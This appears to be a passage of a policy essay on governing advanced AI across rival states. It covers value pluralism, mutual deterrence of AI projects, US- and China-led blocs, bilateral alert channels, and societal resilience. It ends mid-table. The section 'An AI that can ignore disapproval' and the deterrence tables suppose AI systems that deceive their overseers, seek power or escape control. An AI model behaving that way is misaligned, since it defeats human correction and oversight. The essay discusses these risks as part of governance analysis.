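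Stix and Maas cite the scientists who campaigned against anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists kept to a few concrete policy goals, built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 US-Soviet treaty. In nanotechnology, by contrast, a public quarrel between two leading figures in 2003 left people with a caricature of the field. The examples suggest that cooperation is worthwhile, but researchers who want to influence the same officials have far more in common than rival states do.

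The paper acknowledges weaknesses in the method. Because the parties never examine their differences, they may not know when their agreement will break down. A quick deal on one policy can also end a conversation that might have led both sides to prefer a better one. The worst result is an agreement on words alone. Agreeing on "responsible AI development" settles nothing unless the two sides also agree on something specific, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

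Vague wording leaves the decision to whoever applies it. When developers train a model on written principles, annotators often compare pairs of answers and choose the one that fits the principles better. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares these annotators to judges and argues that developers give them too much discretion and examine it too little. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites recent findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of such comparisons. A ban on models that give "substantial help" with biological weapons would have the same problem, so governments would need to agree on the tests and the pass mark as well as the phrase.

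### The polychrome quilt

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, go further and treat lasting disagreement as a normal condition to which AI should adapt. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they speak only for themselves. They take their central image from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a large, many-coloured ("polychrome") quilt.

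Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would end up with one correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians replaced to get different geometries that were just as consistent. They suspect that researchers could likewise drop rational convergence and keep the rest of AI safety.

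Their main evidence is that some disagreements persist even when people get more education, information and time to think. They add that people follow many customs without knowing why the customs work. A society may punish people for breaking a "silly" rule just as it does for breaking one that cooperation depends on, so its members can't easily tell the two kinds of rule apart. Its members also can't tell which of their moral beliefs outsiders would share.

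Leibo and colleagues extend this argument from values to facts, because cultures also differ in what they accept as evidence. That seems too strong for AI policy. Testers can find out by experiment whether a model improves a beginner's laboratory results, whatever the beginner's culture. Leibo and colleagues also accept that better information can settle some disputes.

On this view, conventions, norms and institutions hold a diverse society together. Drivers who have never met follow the same traffic laws, and legislators who disagree about almost everything use the same procedures to pass laws. Some people comply because they regard the institution as legitimate, others out of self-interest, habit or fear. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, the federal government enforced the decision on people who strongly opposed it.

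The paper's best examples come from within countries, where a government can enforce decisions like this one. Rules between great powers have to rely more on legitimacy, habit and self-interest.

Leibo and colleagues propose designing AI for "appropriateness", meaning behaviour that suits its setting, instead of alignment with universal human values. A crude joke may be fine from an assistant that helps comedians but unacceptable from one that handles technical support. They argue that a single system for every setting would have to be bland enough for the setting with the strictest norms, so they propose many specialised systems, along with four design principles.

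| Principle | What it would mean | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual grounding | The system has information about the place, the people and the local customs | Much of this information is private |
| Community customisation | Communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets | Communities may want behaviour that endangers outsiders |
| Continual adaptation | The system keeps learning from approval and disapproval | Users, or the system itself, may manipulate the feedback |
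| Polycentric governance | Users, app developers, platforms and regulators each make some of the decisions | Nobody may take responsibility for the gaps |

The companies that supply the underlying models would maintain basic safety guardrails, and others would adapt the models for particular uses. One guardrail could be a refusal to help with biological weapons, so the scheme allows some universal rules. But such a guardrail depends on the supplier keeping control of the model, because someone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to remove it.

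### Getting started and keeping people in

Leibo and colleagues think AI safety researchers have given too little attention to two collective action problems. The start-up problem is getting enough people to join a scheme before it produces any benefit. The free-rider problem is getting them to keep contributing once they could enjoy the benefit without doing so.

Suppose ten countries could set up a system to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Joining costs each country 2, and once six have joined, each of the ten gets a benefit worth 5. The first country to join pays 2 for nothing unless five more follow, so each may wait for the others. With exactly six members, each has reason to stay, because if it left, the system would end and it would lose the benefit. With seven, any one of them can leave, save 2 and still get the 5, but if two leave at once, the system collapses.

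Disagreements about values make the start-up problem worse. Almost everyone opposes human extinction, but a plan to prevent it has to specify which sacrifices are acceptable, who should make them and what kind of future to protect. Leibo and colleagues note that many cultures rank some sacred values above survival.

The paper proposes countering free-riding with institutions that reward contributors and penalise non-contributors. This is sensible, but the paper describes the problem better than it solves it, because setting up such an institution is itself a collective project that has to start before the rewards and penalties exist.

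### What people would want if they knew more

Leibo and colleagues' main example of the thinking they oppose is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for what a superintelligence should do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts from a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew the facts.

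Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act only where these improved wishes agreed. The AI would weigh strength of feeling as well as numbers, so a firm preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should shut down safely instead of guessing. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky treated the rules about degrees of agreement as provisional, because they might make it too hard to correct the programmers' original design.

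One aim of Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" was to give nobody a motive to fight over the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building one and afraid of making a terrible mistake. He would want their AI to take everyone's considered wishes into account, and they would want the same of his. People who expect to be proved right have little to lose from this rule, and it protects them if a rival finishes first.

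In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Societal and technological progress*, one commenter objected that coherent extrapolated volition looks for existing agreement and does not impose any. An author replied that the designers would have to measure the agreement with methods from their own culture, so the result could look just like an imposition to someone from another culture. Another commenter suggested judging outcomes by whether people would be happier with them in hindsight. An author answered that people cannot coordinate around something they will know only afterwards.

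The commenter is right about Yudkowsky's text. Yudkowsky calls a single "grand unifying theory" of morality "quite unlikely", so Leibo and colleagues overstate how much convergence he assumes. Their practical objection is stronger. Yudkowsky concedes that programmers would have great influence through their choice of starting point, and a rival government would have to trust them to use that influence fairly. His thought experiment also assumes unusually cautious programmers, and governments in a race may not be that cautious.

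### Bargaining between value systems

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask whether people would eventually agree on what makes the future good and act on that agreement. They write for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They doubt that general moral convergence will lead humanity to an excellent future.

People today mostly agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. They compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes without bringing people to the same values.

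They reach this conclusion under both main views of morality. If there is an objective moral truth, it may be so strange that people who learn it won't want to follow it. If there is none, people with different starting points have little reason to end up with the same values.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humanity would achieve most of the value that is possible, which is a very high standard. People could fall short of it and still agree to ban help with biological weapons, because avoiding a pandemic is among the highest priorities in almost every moral view. Their essay is therefore weak evidence against the kind of agreement that AI governance needs first.

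They have more hope for moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care about less. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can recycle in return for Annie not littering, and both think the world has improved. On a much larger scale, people with conventional values might shape the Milky Way while utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, settle other galaxies. Some groups can even share the same resources. For example, people who value pleasure and people who value wisdom could build a society that has both.

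Trade works less well between groups that want different uses of the same thing. Two religions that both value worship but disagree about which god to worship may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. The same could be true of two governments that both want to lead in AI.

A bargain also reflects power. In the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model in game theory, two sides choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without one. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of a resource and value every unit equally. If the first side would get *a* without a deal and the second would get *b*, the first side's share is (100 + *a* − *b*)/2. If both would get nothing without a deal, they split the resource equally. If the first side could get 40 alone and the second nothing, the first side's share rises to 70. It also gets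 70 if it would get nothing alone but could credibly threaten to inflict a loss of 40 on the other side.

Threats are one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's main worries. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who does. Carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates. They also warn that if only a few people hold power, many moral views will go unrepresented.

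*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, considers the easier case of a donor who is unsure which moral theory is right. The donor can divide the money in proportion to their confidence in each theory. Governments have no comparable way to set the shares because each is confident in its own view, so the shares are likely to depend on their relative power.

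### Whether procedures are values too

People who reject a value may also reject the procedure meant to manage disagreement about it. For example, someone who believes God has already settled a question has no reason to put it to a vote. Rawls's approach starts from the belief that people are free and equal, which supporters of a strict theocracy or a caste system reject. Courts, votes and negotiation also favour some ways of life over others.

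A commenter on the quilt paper raised a related worry, that some practices are "moral atrocities full stop" and nobody should compromise with communities that defend them. Leibo and colleagues deny in the paper that their approach is relativist. They argue that even though the content of norms varies, people can rigorously study which methods of learning and resolving conflict keep societies from breaking apart. They also accept firm limits, such as the condemnation of war crimes, which they regard as principles people constructed to protect coexistence.

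This answers the charge that anything goes but largely concedes the point about procedures, because a commitment to peaceful coexistence is a value, even if many moral traditions can support it. Leibo and colleagues can reply that a rule may work without everyone's approval, since some people will obey out of habit, self-interest or fear. That may be enough within a country, but a nuclear power that rejects the procedure can usually refuse to take part, much as the United States objected to the UN's AI panel.

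Gray's modus vivendi is less exposed to this objection because it requires governments only to prefer coexistence to conflict. A government that rejects democracy and human rights may still want to avoid a pandemic. But an agreement on this basis covers less and is more likely to fail when the balance of power changes.

### An AI that can ignore disapproval

The quilt scheme relies on people to correct AI systems by approving or disapproving of the systems' behaviour. A highly capable system might deceive those people, or become too powerful for them to penalise. One commenter on the LessWrong version expected fully autonomous AI, faster and smarter than people, to arrive before 2028, and complained that a theory about polite chatbots missed the point.

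An author replied that rudeness is only today's most common example of inappropriate behaviour, and that the possible harm will grow as people give AI more authority to make decisions. The commenter had also quoted the group's longer paper, which predicted that societies made up only of AI systems were unlikely to emerge on Earth. The author conceded that this prediction did not really follow from the theory.

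In the published paper, Leibo and colleagues recommend "robust, decentralized feedback mechanisms that become stronger, not weaker" when someone tries to manipulate them. They expect some AI systems, like some people, to seek power, and think it is more realistic to stop any one system from dominating than to rid all of them of that motive. Many independent institutions would monitor the systems and penalise misconduct.

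They also distrust long theoretical arguments about what a superintelligence would do, since a hidden error at any step can ruin the conclusion. If an argument has ten steps, each 95% likely to be sound, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60%. That is a reason to be modest about detailed predictions, but a 60% chance of a catastrophe would still justify precautions.

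The reply describes what the feedback would have to achieve but not how to build that feedback. Another commenter pointed out that making a superintelligence follow human norms when nobody can punish it may be no easier than giving it a few basic values, such as not killing people. Decentralised oversight could work while several AI systems have similar abilities and people can still switch them off. If one developer's system became far more capable than the rest before the oversight institutions were ready, other developers and governments might have no way to restrain it.

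## The case for rival coalitions and deterrence

Even a developer far ahead of the rest would depend on data centres that a rival state could disable. Some strategists think fear of such attacks could keep order among governments that share neither values nor rules. Others would rely on a coalition strong enough to set terms for everyone else.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents the best-known version of the deterrence argument. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

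The argument for deterrence starts from what a state would fear. A rival with sole control of a superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival lost control of its system instead, other countries could suffer just as badly. Either danger gives a threatened state reason to act before the system exists, and it probably can, because the most advanced projects need enormous, fragile and expensive facilities. A government that openly pursues superintelligence should therefore expect others to disable the project, and that expectation gives it less reason to try.

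Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. They present MAIM partly as a description of the great powers' current situation and partly as something states should deliberately maintain. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable, respond in stages so that early steps serve as warnings, and let rivals see enough of their work to avoid panic. MAIM is meant above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and each generation builds the next.

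### When the threat would work

Suppose, using invented payoffs, that a state values winning the race at 10 and a negotiated slowdown at 2. To deter the state from racing, its rivals' threat to disable its project must bring the expected value of racing below 2. Whether it does depends on how likely they are to disable the project and how much worse off the state would be if they did.

| If rivals disable the project, the state | Its payoff | It prefers the slowdown if the chance of this is |
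|---|---|---|
| Also ends up in a wider conflict | −4 | Above 57% |
| Loses only the money it spent | 1 | Above 89% |
| Is no worse off than under the slowdown | 2 | Never |

The last row is close to an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They argue that a state would lose only its project in an attack, and would lose it anyway by stopping, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that deterrence can be useful even if the state carries on, because it would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that threats delay a race, which is more modest than the original claim that they prevent one.

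Doubts about control would make deterrence easier. If the state thought it might lose control of its superintelligence and therefore valued winning at only 5, the 89% in the second row would fall to 75%.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and find that AI clearly meets none of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these conditions matter only for a threat of retaliation, whereas MAIM is a threat to act first.

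| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Reply from MAIM's defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear threshold | A launch is unmistakable | Progress comes in small steps | Fully automated AI research is a threshold, and vague threats can deter too |
| Visibility | States can see missiles coming | A rival may hide its progress, or observers may misjudge it | Large projects are hard to hide, and states can agree to be more open |
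| A known attacker | The victim usually knows who fired | The victim may never find out | The fear of disruption deters, whoever causes it |
| A response that survives and succeeds | Each side can strike back after an attack | An attack might fail, or the project might restart elsewhere | The aim is to stop a project, not to punish an attack |
| Control of the weapon | Warheads do nothing by themselves | An AI system might escape control | This gives other states one more reason to intervene |
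| Shared understanding | Both sides know the logic | Few governments have accepted it | Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

The threshold is harder to set than this reply suggests. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, which shows how gradually a company can approach full automation. Nobody has said whether a rival should act at 50%, at 90% or only at full automation. David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, argues that the last stage might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest it would take months or years.

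They also defend vagueness, noting that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has tested where that line is. But Wildeford and Delaney use almost the same fact against MAIM. If an American nuclear threat protects the power grid from cyberattack, it could protect an American AI project too, and China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Both arguments are sound, which suggests that vague threats deter attacks on AI projects at least as well as they deter the projects themselves.

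AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that poor visibility may lead a state to underestimate its rival and act too late, or to overestimate it and attack without cause. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely but attribute the danger to the race itself, since frightened states would consider sabotage even if no one had named the strategy. This is a fair forecast but less convincing as advice, because a government that has publicly promised to act on warning signs will find it harder to ignore a false alarm. Deterrence, like treaties, therefore depends heavily on how well states can check each other's projects.

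*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that MAIM falls short of standard conditions for deterrence. It also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for states to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In his version, an international agreement would come first, so governments would know in advance what it prohibited, whereas under MAIM they might not find out what was prohibited until the first attack.

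### Staying vulnerable on purpose

MAIM can last only if each side remains able to sabotage the other's most important projects. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. States that want MAIM might therefore agree not to protect their projects too well. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep powerful models away from terrorists, so security would have to be good enough to stop a criminal gang but not a superpower. It is hard to see how a company could aim for that level of security, or how a politician could defend it after a theft.

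An arrangement that reassured the United States and China could still frighten other countries. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

The comparison they draw with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme has a similar limit. Those efforts show that a state can set back a rival's technology by force, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. No state has yet tried this against a nuclear-armed rival's most valuable industry.

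Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely the whole chain is if the United States leads and China makes the threats:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months.
- If that happened, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

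Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. The inputs are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them matter, since 80% at each step would give 51%. The second step counts only attacks, but deterrence works best when nobody has to attack, so 25% may be too low for the strategy as a whole.

Delaney treats whether success would be good as a separate question. Someone who thinks controlling superintelligence is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept a serious risk of conflict to get one, while someone more worried about nuclear war or China's future share of power might not.

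Some RAND researchers would reduce the danger in the opposite way. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve little. It draws on the Cold War, which became more stable when missiles on submarines and in hardened silos left neither side much to gain by striking first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurance to resilience. But an AI project that survives an attack may go on to overturn the balance of power, which a surviving missile only preserves. Resilience is therefore most reassuring when each side believes the other isn't seeking dominance.

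### A coalition that keeps the lead

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* for an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and limit its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits with any country that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would eventually do better by giving up the competition and taking the same offer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei has since argued for slowing the most advanced development, though not for a general pause.

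The entente does not need countries outside the coalition to share its moral outlook, because they would accept its rules to get the technology. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave countries civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to build weapons. That programme helped create international inspections, but countries did not always keep their promises. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-designed reactor that it had agreed to use for peaceful purposes. AI suppliers have more control because a company that runs its model on its own computers can cut off a customer at any time. This also makes customers reluctant to depend on the supplier.

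The offer also has to be better than the alternatives. Suppose access to the coalition's models is worth 5 to a country and following the coalition's rules reduces that benefit by 2, so the country gains 3 by joining. If it can instead download a slightly weaker model worth 4, free and without conditions, it does better to stay out. China is already making this kind of offer. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

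MAIM's supporters have a deeper objection to the entente, which is that a coalition seeking clear military superiority through AI would be making the kind of bid they expect China to sabotage. The entente works only if China waits while its position gets worse. A promise by the United States not to abuse its lead might help, and Delaney suggests that developers could design AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. But once the lead was large enough, nobody outside the country could make the United States keep its promise.

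### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led group that most resembles the entente, has a narrower purpose. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel launched it in December 2025. According to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, members cooperate on critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure to depend less on vulnerable supply chains. In practice, this largely means depending less on China.

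Nine new parties signed the group's declaration at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU that day. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, while ITIF counted 25 signatories in August. A larger group of 35 signed a separate joint statement on the opportunities of AI, so a government could support the statement without joining the supply-chain group.

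Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, contrasts its "innovation sovereignty" with the "digital sovereignty" in the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy. According to Brussels Report (2026), he thinks digital sovereignty leads countries to pay for duplicates of what their partners already have. A government worried about losing access to American technology might still consider a duplicate worth the money.

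The EU evidently thought about access before it joined. Agence Europe reports that the Commission took part on the understanding that an earlier EU-US joint statement guaranteed Europe's supply of advanced semiconductors. The Commission also stipulated that the EU would keep its own rules on export controls and foreign investment. The guarantee covers chips, so it would be little help to a European hospital or bank that lost access to an American AI model.

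Critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and ask why it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean reports these complaints but still considers Pax Silica the best-placed group of its kind. Its members coordinate on supplies, but it lacks the central bargain of Amodei's coalition, in which members accept common limits on dangerous AI in return for access to the best models.

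### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, three weeks after the Washington summit, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Pakistan and Kazakhstan also signed, but the major Western democracies did not. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, which suggests that he did not see the organisation as a threat to the UN's work.

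China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and works by "extensive consultation". It has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica, with a founding treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai. However, a treaty that creates an organisation need not restrict anyone's AI, and China's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance.

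China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed, so it did not originate as a response to that group. It may serve as one now, and George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Fortune (2026) that it can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica. Pax Silica appeals to countries that make chips, mine minerals or have money to invest, while the Shanghai organisation appeals more to governments that want a say in AI's rules and help in using it, which many developing countries put first at the UN.

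### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The leaders of both blocs also talk directly. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold new AI safety talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who supported the talks partly because the meetings could show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. Such knowledge can reassure a country about its rival, but it can also help that country choose a target.

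In September, before Xi visited the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York. The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite American accusations that Chinese companies steal AI technology.

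The White House said that Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel and a regular dialogue. But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would move forward when the presidents met again in Shenzhen later that month. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after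 an alert. Gilad Abiri, in a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, suggested that the two sides next discuss a more ambitious topic, what developers must do before they release a system.

An alert channel is useful only if both sides use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that has lost control of a powerful AI model has a further reason to stay silent, since reporting the loss would reveal that it has such a model, and under MAIM that might invite an attack. The two governments could reduce this problem by promising not to treat an alert as grounds for action, though they would find that promise hardest to keep after the most alarming alerts.

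Unofficial talks can go further, because the participants don't commit their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run discussions on AI and national security since 2019. In March 2024 Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Such meetings show that experts from rival countries can agree on what is dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence of what governments would give up.

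### A step towards wider agreement or a barrier to it

Some clubs of countries expand to include outsiders. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began with a small group of mostly Western-aligned countries, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, admitted China in 2001 and Russia in 2012. When rules work inside a bloc, outsiders can join a system that has already been tested. But that expansion took more than half a century, and the new members wanted to sell to the market they were joining. Neither AI bloc yet has detailed safety rules for others to adopt.

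Blocs can also coexist with narrow agreements between their leaders. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports of sensitive technology to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Washington and Moscow still signed missile limits in 1972. Pax Silica likewise need not prevent a US-China agreement on testing or incident reports. But CoCom was mostly separate from the missile talks, whereas advanced chips are both the main prize in the AI competition and one of the easiest things for an agreement to limit. China may refuse to discuss limits on computing power while the United States is trying to restrict China's supply.

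The blocs become a barrier if joining one rules out cooperating with the other. Companies might then face incompatible tests, and scientists might have to stop sharing evidence about accidents. Each bloc would also know less about the other's projects, and deterrence is most dangerous when states have to guess what their rivals are doing. If both blocs accepted the same incident reports and safety tests, they could compete over chips and customers while staying informed about each other's most dangerous work.

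The rivalry has some advantages for smaller countries. A government that both sides want as a partner can ask for computing power, training or better terms, and it loses that bargaining position if the great powers settle everything between themselves. But no other country takes part in the US-China dialogue, the one negotiation that could limit the most capable systems.

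## The case for adapting without coordination

Rivals may never agree on who can build powerful AI, but each society can get better at coping with what others build. Even a country with no seat in the US-China dialogue can protect its own banks, hospitals and power grid. Some researchers think governments should put most of their effort into this kind of preparation.

### Why the effects of AI may take decades

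In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published *AI as Normal Technology* through Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car or the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

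Their forecast separates three stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Then people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work, which economists call diffusion. In slides for a talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan stressed the gap between models and products, and pointed out that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

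A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to check that it is safe, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Electricity spread slowly for similar reasons. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor.

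The forecast fits hospitals better than it fits software companies. AI developers face few of these barriers, and Claude's growing role in Anthropic's own research suggests that diffusion among them takes months. Criminals do not wait for safety reviews either. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need an argument about misuse that is separate from their argument about jobs, and they say in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that they have one.

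### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Non-proliferation means limiting who can build or obtain dangerous AI, for example by licensing developers or banning the release of model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If one developer leaks or publishes a model, the limit fails. Resilience means spreading defences across society. If five barriers each stop half of attacks and fail independently, about 3% of attacks get through, compared with 10% for a single barrier that stops 90%. But the barriers may not fail independently, because an AI system that can beat one defence may be able to beat several.

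Some defences also work better outside the model. A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email provider can see that one sender has written to 50,000 strangers.

The essay makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. Governments can fund research on how people use AI, collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers. They can also strengthen the institutions that would have to respond to an attack. Narayanan's slides add "promote diffusion", because a hospital under attack needs good AI too. The essay warns that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Licensing, for example, could leave a few companies in control of AI. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, notes that this argument does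 not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

As models became more capable in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor still preferred resilience but called for it more urgently. In a May essay, they wrote that policymakers can either invest heavily in resilience or end up having to take extraordinary measures, which would be more onerous and less effective. They thus conceded that governments could run out of time, which supporters of a treaty also fear.

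*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong essay, starts from the opposite forecast but recommends similar policies. It objects that a technology can break with earlier ones even if its effects are gradual at first. It argues that because AI is not normal, defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up, and that the West should keep control of the technology. This last position is closer to Amodei's entente than to anything Narayanan and Kapoor propose.

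Resilience helps least against a disaster that nobody recovers from. If Scher and colleagues are right that a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal, backup power and better hospitals would not save anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep advanced AI under control, and their preference for resilience depends heavily on that judgement.

### Speeding up the defences

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that people should choose which technologies to speed up, favouring those that protect more than they threaten. He called this "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. Such technologies include air filters and vaccines that make epidemics less likely, more secure software, and tools that help readers check claims online. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is right, cheap weapons may require much more policing, but Buterin hopes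 that inexpensive protection can make much of it unnecessary.

Adaptation can begin without a treaty. An air filter works in one school whether or not the next school has one, and a programmer who fixes a flaw in widely used software protects people in rival countries too. But when most of the benefit goes to other people, private investors tend to spend too little. Some technologies also help both attackers and defenders. A tool that finds software flaws is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner, unless the owner gets it first.

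Buterin thought defence might not be enough. In 2025 he proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. That fallback would require the kind of international coordination that the rest of his approach avoids.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy against fraud

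In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offer a method for finding such defences. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given what AI can do and who has it. They think limits on developers will become harder to enforce as costs fall. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth as much.

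The method follows a harm through five steps. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Limits on developers act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. The paper's example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff and steal its secrets. The steps also fit a 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup, in which an employee in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated versions of colleagues.

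| Measure | Purpose | Against the theft of secrets | Against the fake video call |
|---|---|---|---|
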